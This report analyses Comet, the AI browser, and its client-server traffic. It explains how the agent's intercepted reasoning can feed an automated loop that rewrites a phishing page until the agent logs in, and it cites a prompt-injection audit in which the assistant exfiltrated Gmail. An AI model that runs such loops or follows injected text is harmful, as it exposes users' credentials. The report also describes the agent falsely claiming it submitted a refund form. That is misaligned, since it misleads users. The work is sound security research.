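# How attackers can use the traffic between an AI browser and its vendor's servers as feedback

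## How an AI browser works with its vendor's servers

An AI browser is a web browser in which a language model reads pages and acts on them for the user. The model runs on the vendor's servers, so the browser must send them what is on the page, and they send back the model's reasoning and commands. Anyone who can read these messages can learn why the model treated a page as suspicious and revise the page until the model accepts it. The attacker uses the traffic only as feedback between attempts and still has to put text into the model by some other route, such as the page itself.

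The agent is the model together with the software that lets it click, type and navigate. The client is the part of the browser that runs on the user's machine. The backend is the vendor's servers, where the model runs and selects the next action.

The running example is Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. The *Comet* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, dates the browser's release to July 9, 2025. At first only top-tier subscribers could use it; it became free to the public on October 2, 2025, according to a legal complaint summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026). The code is closed, and the index could not establish which model the agent uses.

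Most of what outsiders know about the internals of Perplexity's Comet browser comes from two security teams. Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, online by February 2026, examines the browser's extensions and messages one by one. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* describes live traffic that the firm recorded on its own machine. By the end of that work, a phishing page had tricked Comet in under four minutes, and The Hacker News (2026) covered the work in March. The two accounts agree on the browser's basic design.

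Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* divides the system into two trust zones. The user's machine holds the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers hold the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools, such as those for fetching a page or controlling the browser, create the paths for data to move between the two zones.

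### One task, step by step

Zenity Labs gives the example of asking an AI browser to go to Hacker News, a site that collects technology links, and click on the top one. The task runs roughly as follows, based on that example and what Guardio saw in live sessions.

1. On the client, the user types the request into a panel on the right of the window, which Perplexity calls the Sidecar. The panel posts the request to the backend.
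2. The backend gives the request to the model and opens a stream back to the panel. The model's reasoning arrives there bit by bit, as the model generates it.
3. When the task needs work inside a web page, the backend puts a message into the stream that describes the job and gives the address for another connection. The panel unpacks this message and hands it to a browser extension on the client, which opens the connection.
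4. The backend requests a look at the page. The extension captures one and sends it up.
5. On the backend, the model works out what the page contains, whether it seems safe to go on, and what to do next. The backend sends down a command, for example to load an address, click at a point or type some text.
6. On the client, the extension checks the command against a few fixed rules and carries it out in the user's real browser, with the user's own logged-in accounts.
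7. The extension reports the result and the backend requests another look. Steps 5 to 7 repeat until the model treats the task as finished.
8. The model writes its final answer, which arrives in the panel, and the stream closes.

The client does very little of the judging. The fixed rules in step 6, which Zenity Labs calls hard boundaries, stop the agent from opening the browser's own settings and password pages, local files, certain document types, addresses that Perplexity has blocked and domains that the user has blacklisted. These rules check what the agent is trying to open, but not whether a shop is real. Comet also keeps Safe Browsing, a warning system built on lists of known dangerous sites, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* (November 2025), but a page put up ten minutes ago is unlikely to be on a list.

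That leaves the model to recognise new fraudulent pages, and the model runs on the vendor's servers. Its assessment has to reach the user's machine in some form, even if only through whether a command arrives. This gives an attacker feedback even if the vendor sends none of the model's reasoning. If the vendor does send the reasoning, the attacker learns much more than a yes or no.

### Comet's two channels

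The messages travel over two separate connections, which Zenity Labs traced through the code and the traffic.

One is a stream of server-sent events, a standard web technique in which the server holds a response open and keeps adding messages to it. The stream runs from the backend to the side panel and carries the reasoning, the citations and the final answer. It also carries high-level commands to open, close and group tabs, and to fetch and parse the content of a page. The longer automation in step 3 starts with another message on this stream, which Perplexity calls an "entropy request". Because the stream is one-way, the browser must use a separate request to return anything in answer to these commands.

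The other is a WebSocket, which links the backend directly to the extension that operates the browser and lets both ends send data at any time. The backend uses it to send fine-grained commands: batches of clicks, drags, scrolls and keystrokes given in pixel coordinates, values for form fields, navigation, requests to read the page, and instructions to open new tabs or start a nested task. The extension sends back screenshots and the results of each action. According to Zenity Labs, browser automation has its own connection because it needs fast traffic in both directions, and the separation lets the conversation continue in the meantime. The panel may be displaying text while the extension is halfway through a series of clicks.

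Someone who wants to learn from a session therefore needs both the agent's reasoning and the record of its screenshots and clicks. The clicks alone show only that the agent stopped. The reasoning gives its objections, but the screenshots are needed to see the page it objected to. Guardio had to write its own software to sort the messages into a timeline, because modern web protocols mix many requests into a single connection and it is hard to tell which response led to which click. This is a nuisance, but I would not count it as protection, because a competent attacker has to solve it only once.

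Guardio also reports that the traffic contained far more reasoning than the panel displayed, but does not specify which connection carried the extra reasoning. A defender who removes text from the panel therefore does not necessarily remove it from the traffic.

Some of the reasoning is in the traffic because Perplexity wants users to see it. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* describes an update from the second half of 2025 that added step-by-step reasoning and a record of clicks and scrolls to the side panel, in response to worries about hijacked agents. The AI Agent Index also found visible reasoning and a trace of all activity. This text helps users notice a hijacked agent, but an attacker running Comet can also use it to tune a malicious page. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs*, the same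 round of changes had the agent ask for permission before acting in the browser, although the index's reviewers never saw a request for approval.

### How the agent sees a page

Guardio describes screenshots as the agent's default way of seeing a page. The extension captures the visible page as an image and sends it to the backend, where software extracts the text or analyses the picture. The screenshot includes what a person would notice at a glance, such as the logo, the layout or a clumsy banner, along with anything else on the screen.

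The alternative is a labelled outline, which a tool called ReadPage produces. A web page is, underneath, a large tree of elements, and Zenity Labs points out that the full tree would swamp the model with text and clutter. So the extension uses Chrome's debugging interface to fetch the accessibility tree, the simplified structure that browsers build for screen readers, and sends it up as structured text. Links, buttons, text boxes and other elements that a user can operate get a reference label. A command to click on "submit" then becomes a command to click on, say, element 32, and the extension knows exactly which button that is. The model can also give screen coordinates instead. (A further tool converts the page's text to a plain format, for when the words matter and the buttons don't.)

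The outline makes clicking more reliable, and Guardio thinks it can reduce some basic prompt injection risks. But the page can change after the outline is made and before the agent acts on it, so the agent may click a different element from the one it read about. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

The feedback also depends on which tool the agent uses. An agent that has only a screenshot can flag problems with how a page looks, but it needs the page's outline as well to flag problems with how the forms and links are put together.

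### Has the design changed since?

Zenity Labs found that Comet's extensions, which do not come from the public Chrome store, update themselves from Perplexity's servers. Perplexity can therefore change any detail above without the user doing anything, so a description from early 2026 needs to be checked against the current version.

The largest reported change came in the summer of 2026. On August 20, a Reddit user quoted in The AI Downside's *‘Comet Has Been Gutted’* (2026) complained that using the agentic browser now required Perplexity Computer and its expensive credits. One complaint is thin evidence, but Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, also reported on September 15 that Perplexity had started requiring Computer credits for Comet's core browser control.

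Computer is a separate agent product from February 2026. It gives each task its own secure environment with its own browser and file system, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity Computer bundles rival AI models into one agentic workflow system*. If Comet's tasks now run in a similar browser on the vendor's side, the screenshots and click commands may never reach the user's machine, and a device owner would have less to read. If the credits are only a new way of charging for the old extension, the traffic has not changed. Reports of a price change don't show which is the case.

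At least the outer structure may still be in place. PiunikaWeb (2026) described a June demonstration in which a Computer panel opened inside Comet's iPhone app and worked as it does on the desktop. Two users filed a complaint on November 27, 2026, which, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, still describes an assistant side panel and a bundle of extensions that install automatically and update from Perplexity. The allegations are untested, and the complaint does not give a version number. Perplexity has said that it is studying the claims and will answer them in court, according to Sostav's *Perplexity обвинили в сборе истории просмотров пользователей браузера Comet*.

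Comet probably still splits the work between extensions on the client and a model on the backend. The evidence for the finer details, including the two channels and the screenshot and outline tools, dates from early 2026. Recording a session would show whether a current installation still works this way.

### What TLS protects

TLS is the standard encryption between a browser and a server, the "S" in HTTPS. When a connection opens, the server presents a certificate of its identity, the client checks it against a list of authorities that the machine trusts, and the two agree on secret keys. After that, a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network or an internet provider cannot read the messages or alter them unnoticed, though their size and timing remain visible. TLS protects messages only in transit. The backend must decrypt a screenshot before the model can process it, and the client must decrypt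 a command before the extension can carry it out, so the owner of either end can access the decrypted messages. The usual method on the client side is an interception proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the server. The device owner sets the machine to trust the proxy's certificates. The browser then encrypts its messages to the proxy, which decrypts them and encrypts them again for the server.

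None of this breaks TLS, and developers do it routinely to find faults in their own software. Guardio recorded Comet's agent sessions this way. In *Perplexity Comet leaks your entire browsing history to their servers*, Kaul used a proxy to read the addresses that the browser sends to Perplexity as the user moves between pages. He found the same behaviour in version 149 on June 27, 2026. His test covered background requests and did not involve the agent, but it shows that a device owner could still read some of Comet's encrypted traffic at that date.

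The attacker in this report also owns the device. He installs Comet on his own computer, sends it to his own page and reads his own traffic. He doesn't need access to a victim's connection, so even strong encryption on that connection doesn't stop him. Guardio worries that a page tuned against one copy of the browser could work against the others, since all its users rely on the same model.

### Phishing and prompt injection

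An attacker can aim a page at an agent in two quite different ways, and it is easy to run them together.

Prompt injection is text in a page or email that the agent mistakes for instructions. In the Trail of Bits audit of April 2025, a user asked Comet's assistant to summarise a page that contained orders addressed to the assistant. The assistant followed them, collecting the user's Gmail messages and sending them to the attacker's server. The auditors got this result with four techniques, including text that imitated system instructions and text that imitated a message from the user. The orders can also be invisible to a person. Willison (2025) quotes work by the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, on injections hidden in screenshots, so attackers can use images as well as text.

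Phishing is an older attack that works without giving the agent any instructions. The attacker builds a page that imitates a real one, such as a shop's login form, to collect the passwords visitors type in. An agent that falls for it may be doing exactly what its user asked. In Guardio's experiment, the user asked the agent to log in to a pet shop and request a refund, and the agent tried to do so without recognizing that the shop was fake.

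Deception and injection can overlap. One of Trail of Bits' techniques used both by disguising its injected instructions as a security check. The difference still matters for defence, because a filter that looks for embedded commands can detect them in an injected page but may miss a well-made fake shop, which might contain none. The AI Agent Index describes Comet's safety testing as directed at malicious prompt injection, meaning embedded instructions that override what the user wants. Guardio's page relied on deception instead, and the main defence against it was the agent's own assessment of whether the shop looked genuine.

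## The Comet experiment of March 2026

Guardio tried to get Comet to judge a fake shop genuine. Its researchers built a pet shop page, let Comet reject it, read Comet's reasons in the traffic with its vendor's servers, and had a language model rewrite the page until Comet logged in. This took four versions of the page and less than four minutes. Guardio published the result in March 2026 but did not say when it ran the test or which version of Comet it used.

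In Guardio's 2025 *Scamlexity* tests, Comet bought a watch from a fake Walmart site in some runs but not in others, followed a phishing email to a fake bank login page, and obeyed hidden instructions in a fake captcha. *Scamlexity* predicted that scammers would train their pages against the victim's own AI, and Guardio tried roughly this the following year.

### How the loop worked

The scenario was a refund scam, in which the victim receives an invoice for something they don't remember buying and goes to the shop's website to get the money back. Guardio wrote a request that a user might type to have Comet do this for them. In it, the user tells Comet that a message came from a pet store service they might have joined by accident, and asks it to log in and submit the refund form. The researchers used the same request in every round, so only the page changed.

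Anyone who types the request has already believed the email, since they take it for granted that the account exists and don't ask whether the shop is real. The experiment therefore tested whether the agent would catch a mistake its user had already made.

The researchers made the starting page bad on purpose so that Comet would reject it clearly and give many reasons. Comet visited the page, and Guardio's recording software extracted from the traffic what the agent had seen, done and reasoned. A language model received this record and the page's current code, turned the objections into a list of changes and produced a new version. The loop put the new version online and sent Comet back to it. It was to run until Comet went ahead or the revisions stopped helping.

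Guardio describes the attacking system slightly inconsistently. In one passage, a single AI agent reads the record and rewrites the page, while in the round-by-round account a "critic model" draws up the changes. In both accounts, the loop ran automatically. No real customer lost a password, because the researchers owned the browser and the page and the attacker was simulated.

### The four rounds

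In the first round, Comet took one screenshot and stopped. It returned a prominent phishing warning with alert emojis because the page looked fake. Guardio interprets this as a quick visual judgment, which the agent makes by default when it has almost no context.

In round two, Comet still classed the page as suspicious, but its warning was calmer and much more specific. It now objected to the page's credibility instead of its appearance, because details seemed generic and the login process resembled those typical of phishing pages. Comet had apparently not checked the page more deeply, since Guardio saw the agent use a second tool only in the next round.

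In round three the agent took its screenshot and then used ReadPage to get the labelled outline. It gave another warning and listed its concerns, this time about manipulative intent. The page pressured the visitor in ways the agent associated with fraud. Guardio notes that the same pressure works well on people, so a scam written for people can work poorly on an agent.

Round four produced no meaningful objections. The agent ran its checks, entered the simulated credentials and reported that it had submitted the refund form. The page had no refund form. A real user would have lost a password and received a confident report that the errand was done, which is a good reason not to look any further. (Guardio does not explain where the agent found the login details, which the request did not contain.)

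Comet correctly rejected the scam three times out of four. A scammer who sent any of the rejected versions to a stranger would have gained nothing from that session. The agent's caution failed because the same attacker could return knowing why it had rejected the earlier versions, and Guardio mentions nothing that slowed or blocked the repeated visits.

All the objections Guardio describes also concerned things a page's author controls, such as the page's look, wording and structure. The facts that made the shop fraudulent stayed the same. If the agent had stopped because the user had no account with that shop, the attacker would have learned the reason but could not have fixed the problem by rewriting the page.

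Agents often seem to reject scams on general impressions. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and sent laboratory agents, not Comet, through them, using six different language models. The agents stopped and warned the user in 1,700 attempts, and in 817 of those they stopped before any of the decisive evidence of fraud was on the screen. Stopping early is good for the user, but it suggests that some of an agent's caution depends on signals that an attacker can change without changing the fraud.

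### Why "GAN" is a loose name

Guardio calls its loop "GAN-style" or "GAN-based". GAN stands for generative adversarial network, a method of training a model to produce realistic images or other data. It uses two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into candidate images. The discriminator receives real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights of both networks, the internal numbers that determine what they do. In the standard version, the two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

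min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is the noise, G(z) is the image the generator makes from it, D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an image is real, and E is an average over many examples. The discriminator is trained to raise this quantity by telling real images from fakes more accurately, while the generator is trained to lower it by making fakes that the discriminator scores as real. The generator can improve because the algorithm calculates how a small change to each of the generator's weights would alter the discriminator's score.

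Guardio's account describes no such training. As far as the account shows, the weights of both Comet's model and the attacking model stayed fixed, and only the page changed between tests. The loop also used written objections, whereas a GAN's generator learns from a numerical score. "Automated revision from feedback" would be a plainer name. Press coverage dropped Guardio's qualifiers. The Hacker News described the firm as feeding the traffic into a GAN, and Infobae's *Investigadores logran manipular Comet AI de Perplexity en minutos* (2026) did the same.

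The attack is easier to carry out than its name suggests. Training a GAN takes machine-learning expertise, computing power and a great many rounds, while Guardio's loop took a language model that can edit web pages and a way to read the agent's objections. But a trained generator can produce new fakes on demand, whereas this loop produced one page for one story, and the account gives no evidence that the next scam would be easier to develop.

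The discriminator in a GAN also improves during training, whereas Comet's defences were the same in round four as in round one. Guardio recommends that vendors improve theirs by running the loop against their own browsers and training the guardrails on the attacks that get through.

### One run, with nothing to compare it to

Guardio describes the test as its first end-to-end run and reports no others, so the evidence covers one scenario on one product. This proves that the attack can work, but it doesn't establish a success rate or show whether four rounds is typical or unusually few. IBM's *Perplexity Comet, agentic blabbering, and the shift-left failure*, the programme notes for a podcast, credits Guardio with designing "foolproof phishing websites", but a single page that passed once is weak evidence for that claim.

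The page may have got through by luck, because an agent can treat the same page differently on different visits. A page with a one-in-five chance of getting through on each visit would, without any revision, get through at least once in four visits 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the starting page was probably far too crude to have odds like that, and the objections changed in an orderly way as the page improved. Guardio could have helped settle the question by sending Comet back to the final page another twenty times.

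The larger gap is that Guardio did not run the loop without the intercepted traffic. A warning with alert emojis looks like it was written for the user, so an attacker who read only the chat panel might have found many of the same objections. The traffic contained more reasoning than the panel, but Guardio does not show that the extra reasoning reduced the number of rounds. Testing this would require starting from the same page several times, giving the loop the full traffic in some runs and only the visible warnings in others.

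Wu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that an agent's reasoning can contain more than the user sees. They looked at 220 attempts in which an agent had a specific concern about a scam site, went ahead anyway and wrote a message alongside its final action. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but in none of its messages. An attacker who could read the reasoning would learn that a page had barely got past the agent, and could keep improving it. But Guardio's loop used refusals as feedback, and an agent that refuses usually gives the user at least some of its reasons. The hidden text may therefore have mattered less in this experiment than its prominence in the write-up suggests.

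Guardio also reports no test on a genuine shop. Without one, it is hard to know whether Comet objected in round two because it could tell a scam from a genuine site or because it tends to object to login pages in general. *ScamWorld* included 53 legitimate sites for this reason, and its agents completed between 94% and 100% of the tasks on them.

Across the six models in *ScamWorld*, agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that involved payments but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or wallet access. Comet gave away a password, which these newer test agents rarely did on pages that nobody had tuned against them. The tuning may explain the difference, or Comet may have been more likely to give away passwords in early 2026 than the test agents were later that year. A single run is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

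Guardio has a commercial interest in the result. SiliconANGLE's *Guardio raises $40M at $1.1B valuation to enhance consumer cybersecurity* describes its core product as a detection engine that warns consumers about risky links and fake login pages. Guardio also markets a version to makers of AI browsers and agents, as a layer that keeps an agent from falling for phishing. A widely reported demonstration that Comet falls for phishing is good advertising for both. This is a reason to want independent confirmation, but not to assume that Guardio staged the run. The firm's main advice to vendors, that an agent should stop without explaining why, does not require anyone to buy its product.

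### Does a tuned page work on every user?

Guardio's boldest claim is that once a page works on an agent, "it works on everyone who relies on that same agent". The Hacker News and Infobae repeat it. Guardio's only support for the claim is that the agent's users share the same model. The firm does not report testing the finished page on a second account or machine, or repeating the test on the first.

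Guardio's own earlier tests suggest that a page tuned to fool Comet may not work every time. In *Scamlexity*, Guardio gave Comet the same simple instruction several times on a fake Walmart site. Sometimes Comet refused, sometimes it asked the user to complete the checkout, and sometimes it paid. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports that when its staff tried to buy things through Comet, the browser filled the cart but would not enter payment or personal details. A language model usually picks each word with some randomness, so a session can go differently even when nothing else has changed. Nobody has measured how often a tuned page succeeds.

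Users also phrase their requests differently. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, this lowered the scams' success rate by 24 percentage points and the completion rate for tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. When the researchers asked directly whether a site was a scam, the six models identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them during ordinary tasks. A page tuned against a request that doesn't mention scams could therefore fail against one that does.

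However, the attacker has some influence over the request, because people who believe the invoice email are likely to ask for much the same thing. Guardio's wording is a plausible guess at what they would type, and they are the users the scammer wants to reach.

Model updates limit how long a page stays useful to an attacker, because a different model may respond differently to it. In *ScamWorld*, the share of scam attempts that succeeded ranged from 11% to 35% depending on the model. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern and then made opposite decisions. An update could suddenly stop a tuned page from working, or it could have no effect. But if tuning takes four minutes, the attacker can retest the page after each update and repair it. Updates protect users best when the attacker does not notice them or cannot easily run the loop again.

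Site blocklists work independently of the AI model. Once an address is listed, it is blocked for every user of that list, even if the page would persuade the model. But blocklists miss many phishing sites. Wu and colleagues cite a measurement in which Google Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five, after an average delay of 4.5 days. *LayerX Finds that Perplexity’s Comet Browser is Up To 85% More Vulnerable* (Perlov and Warburg, 2025) reports a test of 100 recently reported phishing pages in several browsers. Edge stopped 54, Chrome 47 and Comet 7. LayerX sold a competing protection, and its finding that Comet mostly lacked the usual filters is hard to reconcile with Guardio's observation, in the same year, that Safe Browsing was active in Comet. In Guardio's tests, though, Safe Browsing did not stop the fake Walmart site either, and it had not flagged the bank phishing page after several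 days online.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that tuning a page against one copy of Comet probably raises its chances of fooling other copies running the same model, especially when their users make a similar request soon afterwards. The size of the increase is unknown, but a page that fooled even one agent in five would be a serious problem if sent to many people.

### Has Perplexity replied, or anyone repeated the test?

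Web and news searches found no public reply from Perplexity to this experiment, and a search of research preprints found no independent replication. No fix has come to light either. The Hacker News reported on March 11 that Perplexity had dealt with a separate set of flaws found by Zenity Labs, but the article mentioned no fix for Guardio's finding and included no comment from Perplexity. Guardio does not say whether it told Perplexity before publishing.

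Perplexity has responded to other security reports on Comet. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) explains that Zenity found flaws that let a calendar invitation take control of the agent, and that Perplexity fixed the browser's part of them before Zenity made them public. When the security firm SquareX claimed that Comet's extensions exposed users' devices, a Perplexity spokesperson called the report "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. Perplexity's lack of a reply to Guardio could mean that it accepts the finding, disputes it or has not given it much thought.

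The closest thing to a follow-up came in August 2026, when Zenity presented attacks on five AI browsers at the Black Hat security conference. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Google patched everything Zenity sent it, while the other makers variously said they could not reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or did not think them worth fixing. The attacks used prompt injection, so they neither confirm nor contradict Guardio's result with a tuned phishing page.

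A fix for Guardio's finding would also be harder to recognise from outside. In one of the Zenity attacks, the agent could open files on the user's computer, and Perplexity could remove that ability. Guardio's attack relies on the agent sometimes misjudging web pages and on its reasons being readable. Perplexity could have improved the agent's judgement or trimmed the reasons at any time since March, on its own servers and without an announcement.

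## Listing what is sent and who can read it

Judging this exposure in a particular AI browser starts with recording its traffic, because the vendor's description can be incomplete. According to *Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser*, Perplexity said that Comet sends the open tab and relevant browsing history to its servers when a user asks the assistant a question. Kaul's recordings show that Comet also sends page addresses to those servers when the user hasn't asked anything.

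The assessor needs their own machine and account, plus an interception proxy. The result should list every field in the traffic, the step it belongs to, and who could read it.

### Recording a test account

1. Set up a spare machine with a fresh browser profile and a new account that holds only invented data, because the recording will contain whatever the agent sees. Write down the date, the browser version, the subscription and every privacy setting.
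2. Record the browser at rest. Leave it open for a while, then visit a few pages with the assistant switched off. No task needs anything the browser sends about those visits.
3. Plant markers. Put a different nonsense word in each place that data might leave from: the visible text of a test page, a hidden part of it, its address, a form field and a second tab. Searching the recording for each word then shows which places the browser copied. A search won't find words inside a screenshot, so open the images too.
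4. Run short tasks whose steps are known in advance, such as opening a page and clicking one link. Film the screen with a clock in view. Include a task that the agent refuses, since its objections are what an attacker most wants to read.
5. Match each message to the step it belongs to.
6. List every field, with its direction, its destination, what triggered it and whether the user could see it on the screen.
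7. Try every link to a stored file from another machine, without logging in. Try again a week later.
8. Repeat each task several times, because the agent may take a different route, and repeat the whole exercise after major updates.

Kaul's test is a good example of how to prepare. Before visiting his own website in Comet, he checked that his proxy held no earlier recordings of the site, switched off the reporting settings, cleared the browsing data and confirmed that he had the latest version of the browser. Any unexpected entry in the recording could then only have come from the visit.

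The list of destinations should include companies other than the vendor. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) analysed the network traffic of the ten most popular AI assistants that run as extensions in ordinary browsers. Nine generated their answers on a server. Two, Sider and Merlin, sent chat and user identifiers to Google Analytics, and Merlin also sent it the user's question word for word. An assessor who recorded only the connection to the assistant's own servers would have missed this. Zenity Labs found that one of Comet's extensions reports errors through a diagnostics service called Sentry, so the contents and destination of those reports are worth checking.

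### Why the messages are hard to match

In older web traffic, a connection usually handled one request at a time, so each response was easy to match to its request. HTTP/2 and QUIC, the newer protocols that Guardio ran into, split messages into pieces and send pieces of many requests over one connection at once. Each piece carries a number that identifies its request, so a suitable proxy can reassemble each request and its response. The assessor also needs to know which decision led to which action, and reassembling the traffic does not show that.

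Comet's design makes this link harder to find because the reasoning and the clicks travel on separate connections. Suppose a remark about a login form arrives in the reasoning stream, and a click command follows half a second later on the other connection. The remark may explain the click, or it may be about an earlier screenshot while the click belongs to a batch the backend had already planned. Nested tasks and background requests add more messages from the same few seconds.

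Labels inside the messages are more reliable than their timing. Zenity Labs found that messages in the reasoning stream include the stage the model has reached, such as checking sources or finalising the answer. Commands on the WebSocket include the name of the requested action. The reference labels in the page outline also help. If a command refers to element 32, the browser should have uploaded an outline containing element 32 earlier. Without such a label, the assessor should record the match as a guess.

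The matching matters for deciding whether the task needed the field and what an attacker could learn from it. It isn't needed to find out what the browser sends, because a planted word that appears in the recording proves the browser sent it.

### What Comet sends

Published findings are enough to fill in five rows for Comet. Nobody has published a test of which fields the agent could do without, so the answers about whether it needs each field are inferences from the design.

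| Data | Direction | Does the task need it? | What it would tell an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Backend to client, including more than the panel displays (Guardio) | The client can carry out commands without it, though the user needs some account of what the agent is doing | Which features of a page raised suspicion, and whether the last revision removed them |
| Commands | Backend to client, mostly over the WebSocket (Zenity Labs) | Yes, in this design | Whether the agent went ahead, which parts of the page it used and where it stopped |
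| Screenshots | Client to backend | The model needs some view of the page, but perhaps not of everything on the screen | On the attacker's own copy, which version of the page the agent saw; on a victim's, private content |
| Page outlines | Client to backend, at the backend's request | For some tasks; a screenshot is enough for others | That the agent has started a closer inspection, and which elements it can identify |
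| Addresses of visited pages | Client to backend, even with the assistant off (Kaul) | The current address during a task; none when there is no task | Almost nothing about how to improve a page; on a victim's machine, a browsing history |

The feedback that helps an attacker revise a page comes mainly from what the server sends to the browser. Most of what the browser sends to the server is a privacy risk for the user, so a vendor could fix every privacy complaint in the table and Guardio's loop would still work.

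Guardio noticed that Comet's screenshots were in a public cloud storage location, where anyone with the full link to an image could open it without logging in. An image might show an inbox, an invoice or a private message, and it is protected only as long as nobody else gets the link. Links tend to spread because software copies them into logs and error reports that its makers do not treat as secret. Guardio does not say how long the images stayed available or whether a stranger could guess a link.

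A user found a similar problem in Perplexity's chat service before Comet existed. In *Perplexity AI User File Uploads Are Unauthenticated!*, Rosehill (2024) describes uploading invented personal files on December 29 and opening them in a browser session that was not logged in. The links to documents included an expiry time, but the images appeared to have weaker protection. This is one user's test of a different product, but it makes the open screenshots less likely to have been an isolated mistake.

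### Addresses sent with the assistant off

Kaul turned off the assistant and every option in Comet's privacy and security settings. He then typed the address of his own site into a new tab. The proxy showed Comet sending a request to Perplexity's search-suggestion service, with the address of his page in one of the request's fields. He first saw this in version 141, and it still happened when he repeated the test in June 2026.

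Shivan Kaul Sahib is vice president of privacy and security at Brave, which makes a browser that competes with Comet. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, explains that Brave is also building an agent that can browse on the user's behalf. His job gives him a reason to look for faults in Comet, but he published the exact request and the steps that produce it, so anyone with a proxy can check them in a few minutes.

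Two Comet users make much the same claim in a lawsuit filed in November 2026. According to the complaint, as summarised in Clubic's *Pour son navigateur un peu trop curieux*, one of Comet's extensions watches the active tab and notifies a second, which handles the assistant's panel and posts the page's full address to Perplexity, apparently so that the panel can suggest ready-made requests such as summarising the page. The plaintiffs say this continued after they had switched off the setting that governs access to their browsing history. According to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, each address was sent with device and visitor identifiers that could connect a person's visits over time. Perplexity's privacy notice of October 23 states that the company records browsing history for users with a synced account, depending on their settings. The court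 had not ruled by the end of November.

Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* notes that an address may contain search terms, account numbers or even passwords. If Comet sends addresses only to provide the suggestions, it is sending sensitive data for a feature that these users had tried to turn off. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that in September 2025 a jury ordered Google to pay $425.7 million for collecting data from users who had switched off a tracking setting. Google has appealed.

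For an attacker tuning a page, though, the addresses are close to worthless. He already knows which page he sent his own browser to.

### Trust zones, and the path they miss

Security engineers usually work out who can read what by dividing a system into trust zones, areas that each have their own owner and their own rules about data. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* uses four of them for AI browsers in general:

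- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the parts of the agent that run on the client
- third-party servers, where the model usually runs
- browsing origins, meaning each website the user visits, with the private data the user has there
- the external network, which is the rest of the internet, attackers included

Trail of Bits then looks for tools that move data between zones when they shouldn't. A tool that fetches web pages can bring an attacker's text into the chat context. Another may copy private data from a website into the chat, and from there to the company that runs the model. Data can also flow from the chat back into a website, such as when the agent logs the user in to an account. Finally, the firm treats every tool that can make web requests as a path from the chat to the external network, because even an innocent-looking request can carry data out.

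An attacker can combine these paths to steal a victim's data. Injected text enters the chat, the agent fetches something private, and a web request sends it to the attacker. Trail of Bits did this in several AI browsers, which it does not name because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure.

In Guardio's loop, the reasoning travels from the vendor's server to the chat context, as the vendor intended, and the attacker can read it because the chat context is on his machine. The loop uses none of these paths, so an audit that looks only for data crossing forbidden boundaries would pass the design. To find the problem, an assessor has to map the data flows again with the attacker as the user.

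### Who sees what

Only an attacker who runs his own copy of the browser both sees everything the client sends and receives and controls the page it reads. He can change one thing on the page and observe how the model's reasoning changes, for as many sessions as his account allows.

A malicious extension on a victim's machine can read part of the same traffic. In 2025 the browser security firm Koi found eight extensions from one publisher that copied people's conversations with AI chat services. Together they had more than eight million users, and seven carried a "Featured" badge from Google or Microsoft. The largest, Urban VPN Proxy, offered privacy protection. Its version 5.5.0, released on July 9, 2025, added the copying and reached existing users through an automatic update.

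When the user opened one of the chat sites on the extension's list, which included Perplexity, the extension placed a script in the page. The script replaced the browser functions for sending requests and receiving answers, so that every message passed through the extension's code. It picked out the prompts, the answers and the times, and the extension sent them to the publisher's servers. Encryption did not prevent this, because messages are readable inside the page. Koi's technology chief explained that the script captured them before they appeared on the screen (reported by Jacobs in *These popular browser extensions protecting your AI chats were actually copying them*). Disconnecting the VPN did not stop the copying. Koi has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells a product that detects risky extensions, but the publisher's own privacy policy states that it collects AI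 prompts and discloses them for marketing analytics.

Koi studied chat sites, not AI browsers. Comet's side panel is a page on Perplexity's site, so a script like this might be able to read the reasoning stream there. The WebSocket is probably harder to reach because it belongs to one of Comet's own extensions, and browsers normally keep extensions out of each other's code.

The publisher of these extensions was spying on users, which means collecting details particular to each victim, such as a diagnosis or an account number. An attacker who wants feedback for tuning a page is looking for what all copies of the agent have in common, such as the page features they treat as suspicious, and he can learn that from his own copy without infecting anyone. Stolen sessions would still show him two things his own copy can't, which are how real people word their tasks and whether a finished page works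 on them. An extension with millions of users could supply both, so the same publisher could spy on users and gather feedback for attacks.

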